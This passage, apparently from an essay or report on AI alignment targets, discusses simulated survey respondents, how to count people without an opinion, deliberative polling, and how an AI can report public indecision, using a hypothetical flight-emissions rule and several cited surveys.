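Fewer than a third of the people wanted A, yet the model answers A most of the time in every row. Counting the ties weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because the method can't represent the view that either answer is acceptable. It can only make the model choose more evenly between them.

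### Simulated people as participants or as judges

A developer could consult simulated people instead of real ones, or use the simulations to judge whether a finished model represents the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI both consulted real people in these projects, and neither describes replacing participants with simulated ones, but both used models to help gather opinions. OpenAI had a model generate different viewpoints and write the answers that people then ranked, so a view the model left out was harder for participants to support. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a model interviewed real Claude users. Many were both hopeful and alarmed about AI, and a survey question that forced them to pick one would have hidden this ambivalence.

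Fully replacing human participants with models remains mostly a proposal. Neumann and colleagues note that the idea has the widest support where taking part could harm people, for example by exposing them to disturbing content. They also cite a finding that two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers to 27 percent of OpinionQA's multiple-choice questions. If a company used such a model in place of the public, a routine software update could change its alignment target even though no one's opinion had changed.

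Developers have already used automated tests to judge models, but those tests used people's answers as the standard. Hitzig and colleagues scored five models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family against participants' criteria, and the models generally met two of the four main criteria for each request. A simulated public would be a much weaker standard because it could make the same mistakes as the model. If the model and its simulated judges both attribute opinions to everyone, the model can get a perfect score while being wrong about half the population.

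### One rule and four targets

Suppose a company is deciding whether its AI assistant should mention carbon emissions unprompted whenever it helps someone book a flight. In a survey, 30 percent of people want it to, 25 percent don't and 45 percent have no view. The company then runs a simulated survey in which everyone has a view, with 60 percent in favor and 40 percent opposed. The table shows what the assistant would do under four alignment targets.

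| Target | Based on the real public | Based on the simulated public |
|---|---|---|
| Drop people without a view and match the rest | Mentions emissions in 55% of conversations | Mentions them in 60% |
| Keep all three shares | Mentions them in 30%, stays silent in 25%, asks the user in 45% | Mentions them in 60%, stays silent in 40%, never asks |
| Follow the larger side | Always mentions them | Always mentions them |
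| Treat the matter as unsettled unless a majority of everyone agrees | Lets each user decide | Always mentions them |

A simulated public with no indecision barely affects the targets that ignore people without a view. It most distorts the two that take them into account, so it would most mislead a company that wants to respect public indecision.

Following the larger side is safe here only because the simulation put the right side ahead. On Verasight's zoning question it put the wrong side ahead, so a company using this target would have reversed its AI's behavior. Even with real people, a lead of 30% to 25% is uncertain. In a random sample of 1,000, the margin of error on that 5-point gap is about 4.6 points. The criteria in *CoVal* averaged about 17 raters each, and 17 people split the same way would be roughly five in favor, four against and eight without a view.

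The result for the last target depends on the threshold the company sets. If it required two-thirds of everyone to agree, the simulated 60 percent would fall short and the question would stay unsettled. A high threshold therefore gives some protection against invented opinions but leaves more questions without a rule.

Keeping all three shares has a practical problem, because "no view" isn't an instruction. An assistant can follow "I want the assistant to speak up" or "I want it to stay silent," but not "I haven't thought about it." It could ask the user what to do, but that approach is the company's choice, not the public's.

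The idea of keeping the shares comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three goals. An AI can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when a user asks, or give each answer as often as a given population would. A simulated public needs the third, called distributional pluralism. In an assistant, it would mean that two people who make the same request could get different treatment by chance, and neither would have much reason to feel represented. For the flight rule, letting users choose serves people with a view better, and it doesn't require the company to guess what the other 45 percent want.

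Some rules can't be left to each user, such as whether an AI should report a user it suspects of a crime. In these cases the company has to choose one policy for everyone, and it matters how the company interprets people who give no opinion.

### What silence should count for

One position is that people without a view have left the decision to others, so the company may leave them out. Most democratic elections work this way, since whoever gets the most votes wins, however many people abstain. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the idea a formal basis in 1996. A single vote matters only when it makes or breaks a tie. A poorly informed person who votes therefore risks overruling better-informed voters who want the same outcome, so she can do better by abstaining even when voting is no burden to her.

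This argument depends on shared goals, and on people knowing that a decision is being made. Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* knew that their votes would produce rules for training a chatbot, so a pass could reasonably mean "let the others decide". It could also mean that someone wanted to get through the 30 votes required before she could add a proposal. A person who says "not sure" in an ordinary opinion survey hasn't agreed to let anyone decide how an AI behaves.

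It also matters who makes the delegated choice. If a company sets the rule whenever the public is silent, it is treating silence as trust in the company. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. Independent experts were trusted by 43 percent. People without a view on a particular rule may be more trusting of companies, but a company can't assume that they are.

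A second position is that people without opinions still have interests, and that leaving these people out biases the result toward everyone else. The political scientist Arend Lijphart made a similar argument about elections in 1997, warning that when turnout is low, poorer citizens vote less than others and so have less influence. The same can happen in surveys, where Berinsky found that people with few resources often didn't answer questions about social welfare.

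In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, dropping people who were unsure about who should regulate AI shifts influence only slightly toward heavy AI users. Heavy users made up 38 percent of the public and about 41 percent of those with a view, while people who had not used AI in the past month made up 16 percent of the public and 14 percent of those with a view. The shift is more concerning on questions where the gap in don't-know answers is larger. On how AI will affect household utility costs, 40 percent of non-users were unsure, compared with 21 percent of heavy users.

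This position is hard to apply because someone has to say what the silent people's interests are. A company could give more weight to the non-users who did answer, but that would assume the others agree with them. Simulating the public makes the problem harder to see, because it gives every non-user an opinion, and the totals then seem to include people whose views nobody has heard.

The third position is that the company should inform people and ask them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls for this purpose. A random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue with other participants and experts, and then answers the survey again. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national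 governments.

Deliberation gives people a chance to form their own view, unlike dropping them or guessing their interests. But it is slow and expensive, and whoever writes the briefing material can influence the result. After several days of discussion, the participants no longer resemble the public they came from, so their conclusions reflect what people might think if they were informed, not what they think now. Some will still be undecided at the end. Brief explanations may not be enough, since Huang and colleagues tried educating participants in their pilots before resorting to screening. For communities with little experience of AI, they recommend a more extensive educational stage and more time for discussion.

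Even without formal deliberation, views can change quickly. Between early 2026 and the summer, opposition to building data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, while the share who neither supported nor opposed them fell from 30 to 25 percent. A company that leaves a question unsettled should therefore plan to ask the public again, and one that sets a rule while opinion is still forming should be ready to revise it.

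Deliberation makes the most sense for rules that affect everyone and are hard to reverse. It would be excessive for the flight rule, where a setting would be enough. Leaving out people without a view is easiest to defend when they knew what the vote was for, had a real chance to take part and chose not to. None of this justifies leaving indecision out of a simulation of the public, because people who were never asked can't have delegated anything.

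### Reporting indecision without being indecisive

An AI can accurately report that many people are undecided without being undecided itself. If someone asks who Americans think should regulate AI, a good answer is that about half favor the federal government, 15 percent favor the states and a third aren't sure. An AI trained to match that distribution would instead answer "the federal government" about half the time and "not sure" a third of the time. Each user would see only one answer and wouldn't learn how opinion is split.

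The model trained on the public's rules in *Collective Constitutional AI* shows why the difference matters for testing. Those rules emphasize impartiality and objectivity. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained the evidence that it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's rules refused to answer. But on OpinionQA's political questions, the public's model declined to give an opinion more often than the other model, and it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the refusals. The public's model therefore scored as less representative of people's opinions, apparently because it followed the rules that a representative sample of the public had asked for.

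An AI needs good data to report indecision accurately. If it relied on the simulated survey about flights, it would confidently tell users that 60 percent of people want to hear about emissions. If nobody has asked the public about an issue, the AI should say so instead of presenting an estimate as a poll result.

Dickerson and colleagues argue that alignment on moral questions means faithfully representing the range of judgments in a population, including disagreement and indecision. An AI advising a transplant committee could do this by telling members that people who were allowed to flip a coin did so 30 percent of the time. The AI would not have to flip a coin itself, and could still apply the hospital's rules the same way to every patient.
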